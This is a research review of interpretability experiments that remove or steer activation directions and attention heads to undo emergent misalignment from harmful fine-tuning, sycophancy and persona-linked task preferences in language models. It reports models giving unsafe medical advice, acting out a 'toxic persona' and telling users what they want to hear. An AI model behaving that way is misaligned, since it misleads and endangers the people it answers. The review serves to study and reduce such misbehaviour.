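The results of Joad and colleagues fit this account. The decision to refuse behaved roughly like a single control, while the style of refusal varied with the direction. A persona is mostly style, though it can also change how readily a model refuses. A direct test would compare ablating throughout the answer with ablating only up to its first few tokens, for both refusal and a persona. If the explanation is right, the shorter ablation should work nearly as well as the longer one for refusal, but much less well for the persona.

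## Emergent misalignment: one direction removes nearly all of it in one model and half in another

Emergent misalignment is a harder test for ablation than refusal, because fine-tuning changes the model's whole character rather than one behavior. Researchers have tried to undo this change by removing a single direction from the fine-tuned model, which eliminated nearly all of the misalignment in one set of experiments and about half in another.

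### Near-elimination in models trained with LoRA

The strongest evidence for a single direction comes from Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned copies of one chat model with LoRA on different narrow datasets and computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 24. Ablating it at every layer cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and ablating it only at layer 24 cut the rate to 4%. These figures come from Appendix M of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, which reviews their work.

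The direction also removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two other models, which were trained on different data with different LoRA set-ups. Directions computed separately in different models had a cosine similarity above 0.8 at all but four layers. All the models started as copies of the same model, so different kinds of harmful data seem to push that model in much the same direction. The result doesn't show that unrelated models share a direction.

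Removing the direction from the update made by the adapter, the small addition that LoRA trains, had far less effect. When Soligo and colleagues did this, misalignment fell only from 17% to 13%. The vector that a rank-one adapter writes had a cosine of just 0.04 with the direction, so projecting the direction out removes only 0.04², or 0.16%, of the vector's squared length. Later layers must therefore compute most of the direction from what the adapter adds. Soligo and colleagues conclude that the adapter depends on the direction further downstream to cause misalignment. The permanent edit that Arditi and colleagues used on refusal would avoid this problem, because it changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

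Soligo and colleagues warn that their result does not prove the persona is one-dimensional. Ablating a single direction can be enough to remove misalignment even if the model represents it in several dimensions. The same is true of refusal, where ablating any one of many different directions works.

### Ten persona features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for such directions in GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, without assuming there was only one. They produced a set of misaligned models by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. They compared these models with the original using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of the base model.

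For each feature, they measured how much its average activity on 44 test prompts had risen after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 candidates. They added each candidate to the original GPT-4o, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

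The strongest feature is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues call this feature the toxic persona. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or satire.

Different features caused different misbehaviour. Adding the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate, while adding a sarcasm feature produced factual errors. Each fine-tuned model showed its own mixture of misbehaviours, and no mixture matched the effect of any single feature. This suggests that several directions are involved, although a sparse autoencoder can also split one broad trait into several features. Wang and colleagues note that Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment,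 so the two studies disagree less than their main results suggest.

The GPT-4o experiments give weaker evidence about removal than ablation would. Wang and colleagues subtracted a fixed multiple of each feature's direction at every token, which can push an activation past zero and towards the opposite of the feature. Their result shows that pushing the model away from the toxic persona suppresses misalignment, but only removing the persona might do less. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was wrong, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment, so its activity was an imperfect guide to behaviour.

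### Half the misalignment in a fully fine-tuned model

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, ran a test closer to that of Soligo and colleagues but got a weaker result. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice using full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights. Their persona direction was the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers.

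Before ablation, 21.4% of the model's answers were misaligned. Ablating the direction in the most effective band of layers reported reduced this to 9.8%, with little change in coherence. Ablating a random direction of matched size left the rate at about 22%. Each figure is based on 800 answers from a single training run.

Drake and Eberstadt also ablated a direction taken from models trained on insecure code, and this did not remove the misalignment. This direction was a stricter control than the random one because it also came from misaligned models. But the result conflicts with the idea that all harmful training data activates one misalignment direction, and with the successful transfers that Soligo and colleagues found.

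The test used the medical model because it had enough misalignment to remove. Full fine-tuning on insecure code produced only 0.34% misaligned answers, while LoRA on the same code produced 3.4%, so the training method can determine whether the persona appears.

### How alike the directions are

Cosine similarity can make two persona directions look more alike than they are. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and two difference vectors may look similar only because both have large components along the high-variance directions. Whitening corrects for this by multiplying each vector by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is the same rescaling that LEACE uses, and it makes activations vary equally in every direction.

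Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. Whitening divides the first entry of each vector by 10, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. The original cosine was high only because of the high-variance first axis.

Drake and Eberstadt compared the persona direction in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B with the one in the chat version. The cosine was about 0.80 before whitening and 0.31 after. The two directions have something in common, but the unwhitened cosine greatly overstates how much.

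Drake and Eberstadt then compared the directions from four kinds of harmful data: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. After whitening, the directions for insecure code and bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Repeated training runs on insecure code gave directions whose cosines with one another were 0.75 to 0.84, so chance differences between runs can't explain the low values. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the persona is a subspace in which each dataset uses a largely separate direction.

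The high cosines that Soligo and colleagues found might also shrink after whitening. But the ordinary cosine still matters for ablation, because ablation acts on the original space. If two directions have cosine c, removing one removes a share c² of the other's squared length. At a cosine of 0.8 this is 64%, which fits the good transfer between Soligo and colleagues' models. The financial and sports directions had an ordinary cosine of 0.57, so removing one would remove only about a third of the other's squared length.

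### Moving the direction into another model

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a persona direction alone can cause misalignment. They took the direction from one checkpoint and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining, a procedure they call a transplant. The recipient had not been through the harmful fine-tuning, so any extra misalignment had to come from the added vector.

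Across three training runs, 2.83% of answers were misaligned with the transplant, compared with about 1.1% with a random direction of the same length. In a larger test, the base model gave 71 misaligned answers out of 2,000 with the persona direction added, 18 with a random direction and 11 with no edit. The misaligned answers covered all eight test questions. Drake and Eberstadt left out a fourth training run because its model gave only one misaligned answer out of 251 usable ones, too few to compute a direction.

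The effect is small but close to the 3.4% that LoRA on insecure code produced in the chat model. Drake and Eberstadt say they needed a second model because the base model becomes incoherent when steered and can't express the persona. But the 71 misaligned answers they counted came from the base model, which fits poorly with that explanation.

They present the transplant and the ablation together as evidence that the persona direction is sufficient and necessary. But the main transplant used directions from models trained on insecure code, whereas the ablation used the medical direction. Transplanting the medical direction had only a modest effect, which was clearly distinguishable from the controls only at the highest strength. So they have good evidence that the insecure-code directions are sufficient and partial evidence that the medical direction is necessary.

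### Removing the direction during training

Researchers can also remove a direction during training, which Casademunt and colleagues (2025) call concept ablation fine-tuning. They ablate chosen directions at every training step, then test the model without the ablation. Because the model can't use those directions during training, strengthening them shouldn't reduce the training loss, so the model should learn the task some other way.

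According to Drake and Eberstadt, this cut misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in a coding version of Qwen2.5-32B and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. Casademunt and colleagues found their directions with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variance, and with sparse autoencoders, then chose by hand which ones to remove. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that choosing by hand was essential, because ablating the leading principal components without doing so also destroyed performance on the intended task. Adding 100 benign examples to the training data worked as well as the ablation.

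Drake and Eberstadt tried the method with only their persona direction, during LoRA training on insecure code. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they ablated a random direction. The model still learned much of the narrow task, writing insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code answers, compared with 10.4% under the random ablation. This too was a single training run.

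Steering the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 away from its persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice had the opposite effect. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs. With random directions, it was 15.5% to 19.4%, no higher than without steering.

Drake and Eberstadt explain the rise as compensation. Suppose the model fits the training answers best when its activations contain 5 units of the persona direction. If the researcher subtracts 4 units at every step, fine-tuning has to make the model write 9 units to end up with 5. Once the subtraction stops, all 9 remain. With ablation, writing more units doesn't improve the fit, because ablation removes all of them.

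They also argue that the persona is a shortcut in the insecure code task, learned because a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn the task separately. For medical advice, they propose that the persona direction is only one part of a change spread over many dimensions of the weights. To test this in the 32B model, they kept only the R largest components of the weight change from medical fine-tuning. Misalignment rose steadily as R increased and levelled off near the rate for the full weight change. If fine-tuning changes the model along many directions, removing one of them may well leave part of the behaviour.

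Their other evidence for a distributed solution is less convincing. Steering a model towards the persona during full fine-tuning on insecure code produced no more misalignment than random steering. They conclude that pushing along one direction can't install the persona. But the compensation account predicts much the same result, because when steering already supplies the direction, fine-tuning does less to train the model to write it.

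Drake and Eberstadt conclude from the medical experiment that removing the direction can backfire when the training data is openly harmful. But their experiment subtracted a fixed amount of the direction instead of removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* draws the same distinction, and in its own experiment, ablating a whole subspace during LoRA training on bad advice prevented misalignment. The rise to 50% is therefore a strong warning about steering during training, but little evidence about ablation.

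### What might explain the gap

Much of the difference between near-elimination and half comes from the choice of layers.

| Study and training method | Direction | Layers ablated | Misaligned answers | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues, LoRA | Layer 24 | All | 17% to 0.25% | 99% |
| Soligo and colleagues, LoRA | Layer 24 | Layer 24 only | 17% to 4% | 76% |
| Drake and Eberstadt, full fine-tuning | Model's own | All | 21.4% to 3.1% | 86% |
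| Drake and Eberstadt, full fine-tuning | Model's own | One band | 21.4% to 9.8% | 54% |

When both studies ablate all layers, misalignment falls by 99% in one and 86% in the other. But Drake and Eberstadt's all-layer ablation also made the model less coherent. They count misaligned answers as a share of all answers, including incoherent ones, so some of the fall to 3.1% may come from answers becoming incoherent rather than aligned. Their 54% figure is more reliable because coherence stayed about the same.

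The training method may explain some of the remaining gap. Drake and Eberstadt measured the cosine between the persona direction and the shift in activations caused by fine-tuning on insecure code. It was 0.17 for a rank-one LoRA, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank one to 1.3% at rank 64. Low-rank training therefore seems to rely more on a single direction, which would make ablating that direction more effective. But they did not train a LoRA model on bad medical advice, so they could not compare the effects of ablation on LoRA and fully fine-tuned models trained on the same data.

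The source of the direction is harder to compare because two papers describe Soligo and colleagues' direction differently. Wang and colleagues describe it as the difference between misaligned and aligned answers from the fine-tuned model, which is also how Drake and Eberstadt built theirs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes it as the difference between the fine-tuned model and its starting point. This second kind of direction would contain everything that fine-tuning changed on average, so ablating it could reverse more of the training than ablating a direction for misaligned answers alone.

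## Bad medical advice and sycophancy: one direction compared with sets of components

If fine-tuning changes many parts of a model, editing a set of components might undo more of the change than removing one direction. A researcher tested this in an exploratory blog post in August 2026, using 36 medical questions and a model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model answered 3 of the 36 questions safely. Removing one direction raised this to 10, and copying in the outputs of 17 attention heads from the original model raised it to 27. These numbers are rough because the experiment used one random seed and a language model judged the answers.

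### Searching 1,008 units

Activation patching usually copies activations between two runs of one model on different prompts. This study instead ran the same prompt through two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a copy fine-tuned with LoRA. The researcher replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's at chosen places, and the fine-tuned model computed everything else.

The method only makes sense if both models use their activations in the same way. This is plausible because LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, and the two models had the same most likely token 83% of the time on non-medical questions. The researcher doubts that the method would work on a fully fine-tuned model but did not test one.

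The smallest unit in the search was either one attention head or one eighth of an MLP layer. With 28 layers, 28 heads per layer and eight slices per MLP, this gave 784 + 224 = 1,008 units. There are far too many combinations to test, so the search had four steps:

1. Rank the units by how much the adapter changed their weights, and keep the top 200.
2. Copy each of these on its own, and keep those that clearly push the model towards the safe option on multiple-choice medical questions.
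3. Score the remaining units on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to find any that disturb general ability.
4. Build up a set greedily. Add the best remaining unit, and keep it if the medical score improves and the science score stays within a limit.

The search ended with 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices, although the adapter was in the MLP layers. The researcher suggests that fine-tuning redirected existing mechanisms rather than building a new one. One piece of evidence is a rank correlation of −0.167 between how much the adapter changed a unit and how much that unit affected behaviour.

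This evidence is weak. An adapter confined to the MLPs doesn't change any head's weights, so all 784 heads would tie at zero in the first ranking. The post doesn't explain how any heads passed that step. The heads would behave differently only because their inputs had changed, and restoring their original outputs may work by stopping the adapter's effects from spreading through attention.

### Seven conditions, one set of questions

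The judge rated every answer without knowing which condition had produced it.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned, one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned, safety instruction in the system prompt | 10 | 3 | 23 |
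| Fine-tuned, no repair | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, one crosscoder feature | 1 | 4 | 31 |

With the heads copied, the model based a child's dose on body weight instead of recommending a flat 500 mg, and it treated chest tightness after climbing stairs as a possible heart problem.

The direction was the difference between the two models' average activations on the same medical prompts. Removing it prevented some unsafe answers, but a written instruction produced at least as many safe ones. A crosscoder is a dictionary of features trained on two models at once, which can reveal features that only one of them has. Here it found none specific enough to the fine-tuned model, and the closest candidate responded to chat formatting. The last row therefore shows that the crosscoder failed to find the behaviour, and doesn't test the removal of a well-chosen feature.

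With 36 questions, the gap between 27 and 23 safe answers could easily be chance, though the gap between 1 and 9 unsafe answers is less likely to be. In another comparison, which used 30 questions, Qwen with copied heads gave 25 safe answers and the original Qwen gave 22. This repair is unlikely to have made the model safer than the original, so differences of about three answers probably mean little.

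The researcher repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B. At first the search stopped at five units and barely helped. After the researcher tried 13 settings of the limit on the science score, the search found 14 units, which raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30. The original Llama gave 24 safe answers.

All these questions are about medicine, like the fine-tuning data, so the study measures the trained behaviour and not emergent misalignment. The two may be closely linked. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) examined which words fine-tuning reinforces most in medical-advice data. In Llama, these were less often medical terms and more often expressions of unwarranted certainty. Leaving the most reinforced words out of the training loss cut emergent misalignment 23-fold in Llama and 36-fold in Qwen. Bad medical advice may therefore teach a general manner of answering, but the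 blog post doesn't show whether copying the 17 heads would remove that manner from answers on other subjects.

### What copying has that ablation lacks

Copying heads and removing a direction differ in the values they substitute, as well as in the number of parts they edit. Copying uses activations that a safe model has just computed for the same question. Each head in this model outputs 128 numbers per token, so copying 17 heads replaces 2,176 numbers per token with values suited to the prompt. Copying all 1,008 units would reproduce the original model. Removing a direction sets the component along that direction to zero, whatever the question.

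A fairer test would change one thing at a time. One option is to keep the single direction d but copy its value from the original model. If h is the fine-tuned model's activation and h₀ the original model's activation at the same token, the edit is

h′ = h + ((h₀ − h)·d) d

If this repaired the model as well as copying the heads did, the advantage would come from the original model's activations and not from editing many components. The post doesn't report this test or the opposite one, which would silence the 17 heads without copying anything.

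The direction was at a disadvantage in two other ways. The search chose the heads for their effect on medical answers, whereas the direction was a plain average, and the results on refusal show how much the choice of direction matters. The table also seems to report removal at a single layer, because every condition in it scored 100% on ARC-Easy, and removal at all layers lowered that score to 89%. In the two earlier studies of emergent misalignment, ablation at all layers removed much more of the misalignment than ablation at one layer or one band of layers.

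The test on written answers also had no random control for the copied heads. On the multiple-choice questions, copying the 17 chosen heads moved the score towards the safe option by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. But copying the chosen heads also moved the science score by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so their effect extended beyond medicine.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ran a similar experiment with this control, and measured emergent misalignment itself. They trained three LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-3B, each on a different kind of harmful advice. For each version they computed a direction separating misaligned from aligned answers. They then copied one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original, and ranked the heads by how far each moved the activations towards that direction. Finally,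 they replaced the outputs of the top five heads in the fine-tuned model with the original model's.

| Training data | Misaligned, no edit | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The figures for random heads are averages over ten sets from the same layers. Coherence did not fall. Three heads were in the top five of all three models. A few heads clearly matter, which fits the claim in *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) that three heads control persona and style. But the test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. The effect was weakest for medical advice, where the advantage over random heads could be anywhere from 2 to 20 percentage points.

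Haseeb and Tahir did not ablate the direction, so their results don't show whether intervening on heads works better. On ten other questions, they silenced the chosen heads without copying anything from a clean model. This reduced the model's preference for prewritten misaligned answers several times more than silencing random heads did. Some of the effect therefore doesn't depend on copying from a clean model, although they don't report any answers the model wrote itself in this test.

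### Repairing a model and corrupting one

In the blog post, the researcher also tested whether the direction can make the original model unsafe. On 15 questions, they added it at layer 15, scaled to half the length of the model's own activation.

| Model and edit | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Original, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Original, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |
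| Fine-tuned | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The researcher concludes that the direction carries part of the bad behaviour but can't produce it in the original model. The researcher suggests that a small intervention restores the safe behaviour because the frozen original weights can still produce it. The original model has no bad behaviour to restore, and fine-tuning may have added nothing compact enough to transfer.

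The asymmetry is less clear than this suggests. Removing the direction gained five safe answers and adding it lost five, but unsafe answers fell by seven after removal and rose by only two after addition. Adding a random direction also lost two safe answers, leaving 12 out of 15, compared with 9 for the real direction. With so few questions, that difference is too small to show that the damage was specific to the real direction. The researcher also never copied the 17 heads from the fine-tuned model to the original, so the successful repair and the failed corruption used different methods.

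Other experiments suggest that copying from the fine-tuned model into the original could work. For the dispositions tested in *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), giving the original model the fine-tuned model's processing of the prompt was enough to bring out the behaviour. When Haseeb and Tahir copied their five heads into the original model, its activations moved towards the misalignment direction by about a fifth of the full difference for medical advice, and by about half for the other two. They did not check what the model then wrote.

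A single vector can also succeed. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misbehave by adding their toxic persona feature, and Drake and Eberstadt's transplant had a small effect. Informal experiments have had mixed results. The vectors in *emergent misalignment on a budget*, which came from adapters trained at a single layer, only partly reproduced the misalignment. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, a researcher optimised a vector on one example until the model wrote harmful code, and the same vector produced harmful answers to unrelated questions. An optimised vector can be much better at causing a behaviour than one computed as an average difference, so the failed injection is evidence only about the vector that was tested.

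### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

Adding the direction to the original model eliminated its average preference for safe options on the multiple-choice test, but 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe. The test score was the logit of the safe option minus the logit of the unsafe one, averaged over questions. Adding the direction cut this score from +25.1 to −0.2, while adding the random direction cut it only to +19.9.

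A margin of −0.2 means that, on average, the model had almost no preference between the two options, not that it had come to prefer bad advice. The margin also compares two prewritten options at a single token. When the model writes freely, it can give an answer that resembles neither option, or add a warning several sentences later. A large change in the margin may not change the model's choice, since the model picks the safe option at +1 just as it does at +25.

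The same score was a poor measure of the repairs. The safety instruction scored +12.7 and the three examples scored +11.7, although the examples produced more than twice as many safe answers. Copying the heads scored only +14.2, compared with +25.6 for the original model, even though the written answers were almost as safe as the original model's.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found a similar gap for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers removed all attention heads from several models and then restored the most important ones. In Mistral 7B, this moved the margin from −1.43 to −0.87, but the model still never agreed with the user. In Gemma 2 2B, restoring two of 208 heads returned sycophancy to its normal rate of 32%.

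### Removing sycophancy

The blog post's other experiments measure traits of the ordinary chat model with about 150 two-choice questions per trait. The model chose the sycophantic option 97% of the time. Removing one attention head at layer 19, or one MLP slice at layer 18, changed this rate by at most three percentage points.

The researcher ran the greedy search again, setting each unit's output to zero instead of copying it from another model. The search selected nine heads in layers 10 to 16 and three MLP slices. Zeroing all 12 units lowered sycophancy from 97% to 78%. Agreeableness stayed at 99%, risk-seeking fell from 43% to 42%, and the science control fell from 98% to 95%.

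The researcher describes this as removing about a fifth of the trait. But a model that guessed would score 50%, so the score fell by 19 of the 47 points above guessing, or about 40%. Most of the trait remains by either measure, so editing many components was not enough here. This suggests that the medical repair worked partly because it had a clean model to copy from, but the evidence is weak because the two behaviours differ.

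Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, removed more sycophancy with fewer attention heads. They used factual questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user stated a wrong opinion. They copied head outputs from the run without the opinion into the run with it. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the outputs of four heads cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Copying those of ten heads cut it to 18.6% in Mistral 7B and 23.0% in Gemma 2 9B.

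They explain that copying is more precise than zeroing because the two runs differ only in the user's opinion, so copying changes only the part of a head's output that depends on that opinion. Zeroing the head also removes everything else it does, much as ablating an entangled direction removes more than the intended behavior.

Chat training mostly strengthened opinion heads that the base model already had. Seven of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads were also among the ten strongest in the base model, but chat training more than doubled their average effect. This supports the blog post's idea that training can change behaviour by redirecting existing parts, although the evidence comes from ordinary chat training, not harmful fine-tuning.

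The heads also depended on how the user applied pressure. When the user only asked whether the model was sure, without suggesting an answer, only four of Llama's ten strongest heads were the same. Sycophancy therefore involves at least two mechanisms, and a direction averaged over both could represent each poorly. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) also identifies three heads in sycophancy that can substitute for one another, which would explain why removing one unit often has little effect.

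Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) make the closest peer-reviewed comparison of one direction with a set of attention heads in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked models factual questions, expressed doubt about the answers, and counted how often the models changed a correct answer to a wrong one. They then steered the models away from sycophancy by intervening on either the residual stream at one layer or a selection of heads. The directions came from linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on activations.

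| Model | No steering | Residual stream | Attention heads | Random directions in heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.7% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.7% | 44.2% | 25.0% | 42.7% |

The probe in Gemma's residual stream was 99.6% accurate, yet steering along its direction did nothing useful. In Llama, steering the residual stream did no better than steering the heads along random directions. Both edits used fixed directions, so activations copied from a clean run can't explain why steering the heads worked better. But the experiment tested steering rather than ablation, and the samples were small. The reported percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, about half of which Gemma first answered correctly, so steering the heads led to about four fewer reversals. The result for Llama is much stronger, with reversals falling from roughly 44 to 21.

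### Readable in one place, produced in another

A probe can detect a trait in activations that do little to produce it. In the blog post, the researcher trained a probe at each layer to distinguish a system prompt that switched a trait on from one that switched it off. The probes worked best at layer 21 for sycophancy and layer 20 for agreeableness and risk-seeking, but the heads in the 12-unit set were all in layers 10 to 16. The researcher puts the gap at about six layers, though the most important block for sycophancy was the MLP at layer 18, only three layers before the probe's peak.

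The gap makes sense because the residual stream accumulates information, so the best layer for reading a trait can be a poor place to remove it. Suppose a head at layer 14 adds 2 units along direction u when the trait is present, and an MLP at layer 18 responds by adding 10 units along direction v. If the noise is similar at both layers, a probe at layer 21 will detect the trait much more reliably than one at layer 14. But if the model's answer depends only on u, ablating v at layer 21 won't change the answer, while removing the head at layer 14 removes both signals.

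Part of the gap may come from the design of the experiment. The probes learned to recognise an instruction in the prompt, while the removal tests measured how the model behaves by default. Recognising an instruction and producing default behaviour may involve different parts of the model.

Chen and colleagues found a similar gap without this problem. In Llama, the user's opinion began to affect the answer around layer 12. The logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to earlier activations, did not reveal the answer until after layer 16. Probes on the earlier heads could already detect which answer the user preferred, so the layer where a signal seems to appear depends on the method used to read it.

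Interventions in other settings confirm that a model need not use a signal that a probe can read. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma 2 9B and found that the features matching the probe's direction overlapped by only about 12% with those driving the model's output. Ablating features from both groups flipped up to 27% of outputs. Ablating the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, found that steering along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength tested, while replacing the whole activation changed the answers at certain layers.

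*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the reverse case in vision models that count objects. Patching some middle-layer activations changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. A researcher who chooses a persona direction by probe accuracy can therefore pick one that doesn't affect the model's output and miss one that does.

### Removing three traits at once

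In the blog post, the units behind sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness barely overlapped, and removing one trait did not affect the other two. The researcher then removed all three traits with a single set of 17 units, which had an unexpected side effect.

| Trait | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (target) | 97% | 75% |
| Agreeableness (target) | 99% | 87% |
| Conscientiousness (target) | 95% | 74% |
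| Psychopathy | 9% | 35% |
| Narcissism | 20% | 36% |
| Machiavellianism | 14% | 26% |

The researcher suggests that the polite Assistant character normally suppresses the darker traits, and that weakening it lets them return. But all six scores moved towards 50%, which would also happen if the model had become worse at answering this kind of question. The science control fell by only seven points, so the model had not failed completely.

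However, the science test can miss damage to the model's answers about character. In the search for sycophancy units, the three highest-scoring candidates were heads in layer 0, and all three passed the test. Removing them one at a time lowered agreeableness from 99% to 51%, 57% and 82%, and 51% is close to guessing. The post has no written answers for these traits, so we can't tell whether the model had developed a darker character or was just choosing more randomly.

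## Task preferences: a direction that steers choices but can be removed without changing them

A persona also shows in which tasks a model picks when it has a choice. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and steering with it controlled these choices almost completely. Removing it left the choices almost the same, so the direction is sufficient to change the model's choices but not necessary for them. Removing random directions changed more choices than removing this one.

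### From choices to a preference vector

The researchers showed the model two tasks at a time and let it choose which to complete. The pool of 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They then gave each task a number, its utility, so that differences in utility explained the choices as well as possible. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the same project, gives the formula. If μ_A and μ_B are the utilities of two tasks, then

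P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utility each get chosen half the time, and a task that is one unit ahead gets chosen 84% of the time.

Next, they ran the model on each task alone and recorded the residual stream at the token that closes the user's turn. They trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from this activation x:

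predicted utility = w·x + b

The probe's weights w are the preference vector. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data, the correlation was still 0.83. A probe trained on text embeddings from a separate model did worse, which suggests that the vector captures more than what each task is about.

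The probe's predictions also change when a prompt changes what the model prefers. Prompts such as "you adore cheese" moved the predictions and the choices together, with a correlation of about 0.95 on tasks about the prompt's subject. The probe scored harmful answers lower than benign ones under the default Assistant, but higher under a prompt for a cruel character.

### Steering the choice

To steer the model, Gilg and colleagues added a multiple of the vector to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracted the same multiple from those on the other's, at layer 23 of 62. The added vector was at most 6% as long as the average activation at that layer. As the steering strength went from −6% to +6%, the probability that the model chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A random vector of the same length had no effect. The researchers settled on this range after looking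 at the results, so the probabilities at its two ends may slightly overstate the effect.

Steering only one of the two tasks produced about half as large a change. In the earlier write-up, which used a direction from layer 31, steering shifted the choice by only about 17 percentage points, even though the researcher picked pairs on which the model's choices were split. The difference in layer probably explains much of the smaller effect, since steering worked best between layers 17 and 26, while the probe's predictions were best at around layer 32.

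The same vector also steered other personas, although Gilg and colleagues computed it only from the default Assistant's choices. They tested it on six characters set by a prompt, including a mathematician, a slacker and the cruel character. On average, the probability of choosing the steered task went from about 0.05 to about 0.95. Steering could make the cruel character pick a helpful task, so the vector does more than strengthen obedience to the persona prompt. On open-ended questions, steering made the cruel character crueller, but the Assistant's rating for evil stayed at the bottom of the scale.

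An accurate probe did not guarantee effective steering. In Qwen 3.5 122B, a larger model, the probe was even more accurate, with a correlation of 0.95, but steering moved the choice by only 0.06 in a pilot on ten pairs of tasks. Making the vector up to 40 times longer did not increase the effect much.

### Removing the vector

For the ablation, Gilg and colleagues projected the preference vector out of the residual stream at every token, at one or more layers, and had the model choose again. For each pair, they generated three answers and took the most common choice. Their score is the share of pairs on which this choice matched the unedited model's. They repeated the procedure with five random directions.

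| Direction removed | Agreement with the unedited model |
|---|---|
| Preference vector | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Random directions | 0.75 to 0.97 |

The result in the first row held at every layer tested, including layer 23, where steering worked best. Removing the preference vector changed the choice on only 1–2% of pairs, while removing a random direction changed it on 3–25%.

A model that picked at random would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.98 rules out any large loss of preference, but a small loss is still possible. Suppose the unedited model always chooses task A, and ablation lowers this to 92%. The majority of three answers would still be A about 98% of the time. The score also measures only whether choices changed, so a low score could mean either that the model had different preferences or that its choices had become erratic. Fitting new utilities after the ablation would distinguish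 between the two.

### Is the choice spread over many directions?

Gilg and colleagues' simplest interpretation is that the model computes its choice from many directions, so removing one has little effect. They have some evidence for this. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated. Each new probe predicted the utilities of tasks similar to those in the training data almost as well as the last. The second direction also predicted the preferences of prompted personas nearly as well as the first (median correlation 0.55, compared with 0.58). But after the first removal, predictions for topics outside the training data became much less accurate, so the later probes may have relied on facts about particular topics.

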